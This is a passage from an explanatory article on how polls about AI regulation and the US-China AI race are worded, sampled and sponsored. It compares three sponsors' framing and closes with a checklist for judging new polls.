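Pew Research Center (2026) found that removing bogus respondents reduced most kinds of error and trap questions improved the data somewhat, but that no method was certain to work. Researchers disagree about how often chatbots fill in surveys. Gary Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, cites a study that found signs of AI in 6 to 20 percent of responses on most of the panels it tested. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another study that found little sign of a widespread problem outside one platform, Amazon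 Mechanical Turk.

Langer, who runs a polling firm, also quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) as calling it "misleading" to report a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample. The 5.5-point margin for the two ban polls is therefore only a rough guide. He cites research that found smaller wording effects in probability panels. The 42-point difference in support for the ban comes from an opt-in sample, so a probability panel might show a smaller one.

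Kennedy accepts that probability and opt-in polls can give similar results for adults as a whole, and that badly weighted probability polls can also go wrong. In 2026, 64 percent of AP-NORC's probability panel and 71 percent of an Economist/YouGov opt-in sample thought AI was developing too fast. Both are clear majorities, despite the seven-point gap.

### Three sponsors and their wording

When the AI Policy Institute launched in 2023, it wanted to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and planned to advocate caution, according to its *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, wants one national AI policy instead of different state laws. America's New Majority Project looks for issues and language that "resonate with and mobilize" the voters it hopes to reach.

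| Sponsor | Wording | Which way it leans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" | Toward regulation, by stating the risk as a fact | 84% agreed that Congress should address it |
| TechNet, November 2025 | "adversaries of the United States, like China, could be winning the race" | Toward worry about rivals, by suggesting that China may be ahead | 69% very or somewhat concerned |
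| America's New Majority Project, May 2024 | "China and the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader" | Toward speed, by presenting this as a possible result of slowing down | 43% called Chinese leadership the greater risk, 36% rapid US development |

The AI Policy Institute says it used balanced framing and no "advocacy-push items". Most of its support-or-oppose questions give arguments for both sides, but the statement about losing control does not, and neither do the questions offering a choice between a ban, mandates and no regulation. In those questions, respondents read that mandates would help prevent AI from being used to create bioweapons, with no mention of cost or delay. They also read that, without regulation, users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.

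America's New Majority Project worded its warning about China in favor of speed, but its opening question may have favored limits. "As quickly as possible" is an extreme position, so someone who wanted fairly fast development with a few rules would probably have chosen limits. The project used the same wording before and after the warning, so this affects the level of support more than the change between the two questions.

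TechNet commissioned Morning Consult to survey 1,978 registered voters from November 22 to 24, 2025. In the full results, 69 percent were concerned that adversaries could be winning in AI, including 33 percent who were very concerned and 36 percent who were somewhat concerned. Yet 25 percent thought China was leading and 48 percent thought the United States was, so at least 17 percent were concerned even though they thought the United States was ahead. The 69 percent figure also doesn't show what voters wanted done, since a person worried about China could favor faster development, export controls or a treaty.

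TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025), an earlier poll with the same question, found that 70 percent were concerned, including 38 percent who were very concerned. Strong concern had fallen by about five points by the later poll, a drop that isn't visible in the combined figure.

Pew's and TechNet's respondents differed sharply on which country is ahead in AI. In Pew's poll, taken seven months after TechNet's, 12 percent said the United States was ahead and 36 percent said China was. Pew offered "about equal" as an answer and TechNet did not, but even if everyone who chose "about equal" had picked the United States, the American share would have been only 30 percent. The rest of the gap could come from the different samples, from TechNet's phrase "leading the race in the development and implementation", or from a real change in opinion.

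TechNet's survey asked twice whether respondents wanted a single national AI policy or 50 states each mandating their own, with no "not sure" option. Support for a national policy was 71 percent the first time and 75 percent the second, and TechNet used the second figure as its headline result. Between the two, respondents answered 12 questions about the harm that conflicting state laws could do, including making it harder to "beat adversaries like China". Only one of the 12 mentioned an argument for state regulation.

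In the same week, Democratic-leaning critics of a federal ban on state AI laws could cite Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), in which 34 percent wanted a single national standard that states could not exceed and 53 percent wanted a national minimum that states could add to. People who favored a national minimum also had good reason to choose a national policy over 50 separate ones in TechNet's poll, so they could appear on opposite sides in the two polls.

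ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticizes a Blue Rose Research poll for a similar problem. The poll made respondents choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit while eliminating jobs. ITIF calls such choices "false and tendentious dichotomies", and adds that the public's worries about AI are real. The same objection applies to TechNet's choice and to any poll whose only options are slowing down alone or racing China.

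### What counts in the sponsors' favor

All three sponsors publish their question wording and results, so outsiders can find these problems. They also publish results that don't help them much. The AI Policy Institute reported that its ban lost to milder rules, and conceded in its own summary that the size of the majority for oversight "depends on the question". America's New Majority Project acknowledged that rapid development was still a minority position after its warning about China.

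The AI Policy Institute also paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023, and says the results "tracked closely". Its 2026 report gives no figures for that comparison, but polls by organizations without an obvious stake found similar views. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 percent of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. CBS News found, as the AI Policy Institute did, that people prefer something milder than stopping AI development.

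Americans agree less about slowing AI when competition with China is a consideration. Goddard reports that the Politico Poll found respondents split over slowing down if the United States might fall behind. The large majorities for safety rules in sponsors' polls are probably real, but they are a poor guide to whether Americans would support slowing down in that case.

### A checklist for a new poll on AI and China

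1. Read the exact question, and the questions before it. If the sponsor has published only a headline and a percentage, wait for the wording.
2. Identify the alternative. Support for a pause over no regulation says little about support for a pause over safety standards.
3. Check what China does in the question. It might pause too, carry on or break an agreement, or the pollster might mention it only as a threat.
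4. Check who would have to slow down, and whether anyone would inspect them.
5. Look for the "not sure" share. If it is large, work out the result among people who chose a side, and treat both figures as possible readings.
6. Find out who answered and how the pollster recruited them. AAPOR's disclosure rules require researchers to state whether a sample is random or opt-in. Be especially careful with young people and small minorities in opt-in polls.
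7. Look up what the sponsor wants, then find a poll from someone who wants the opposite or has no position.
8. Before accepting a trend, make sure that the wording, the answer options and the population stayed the same.
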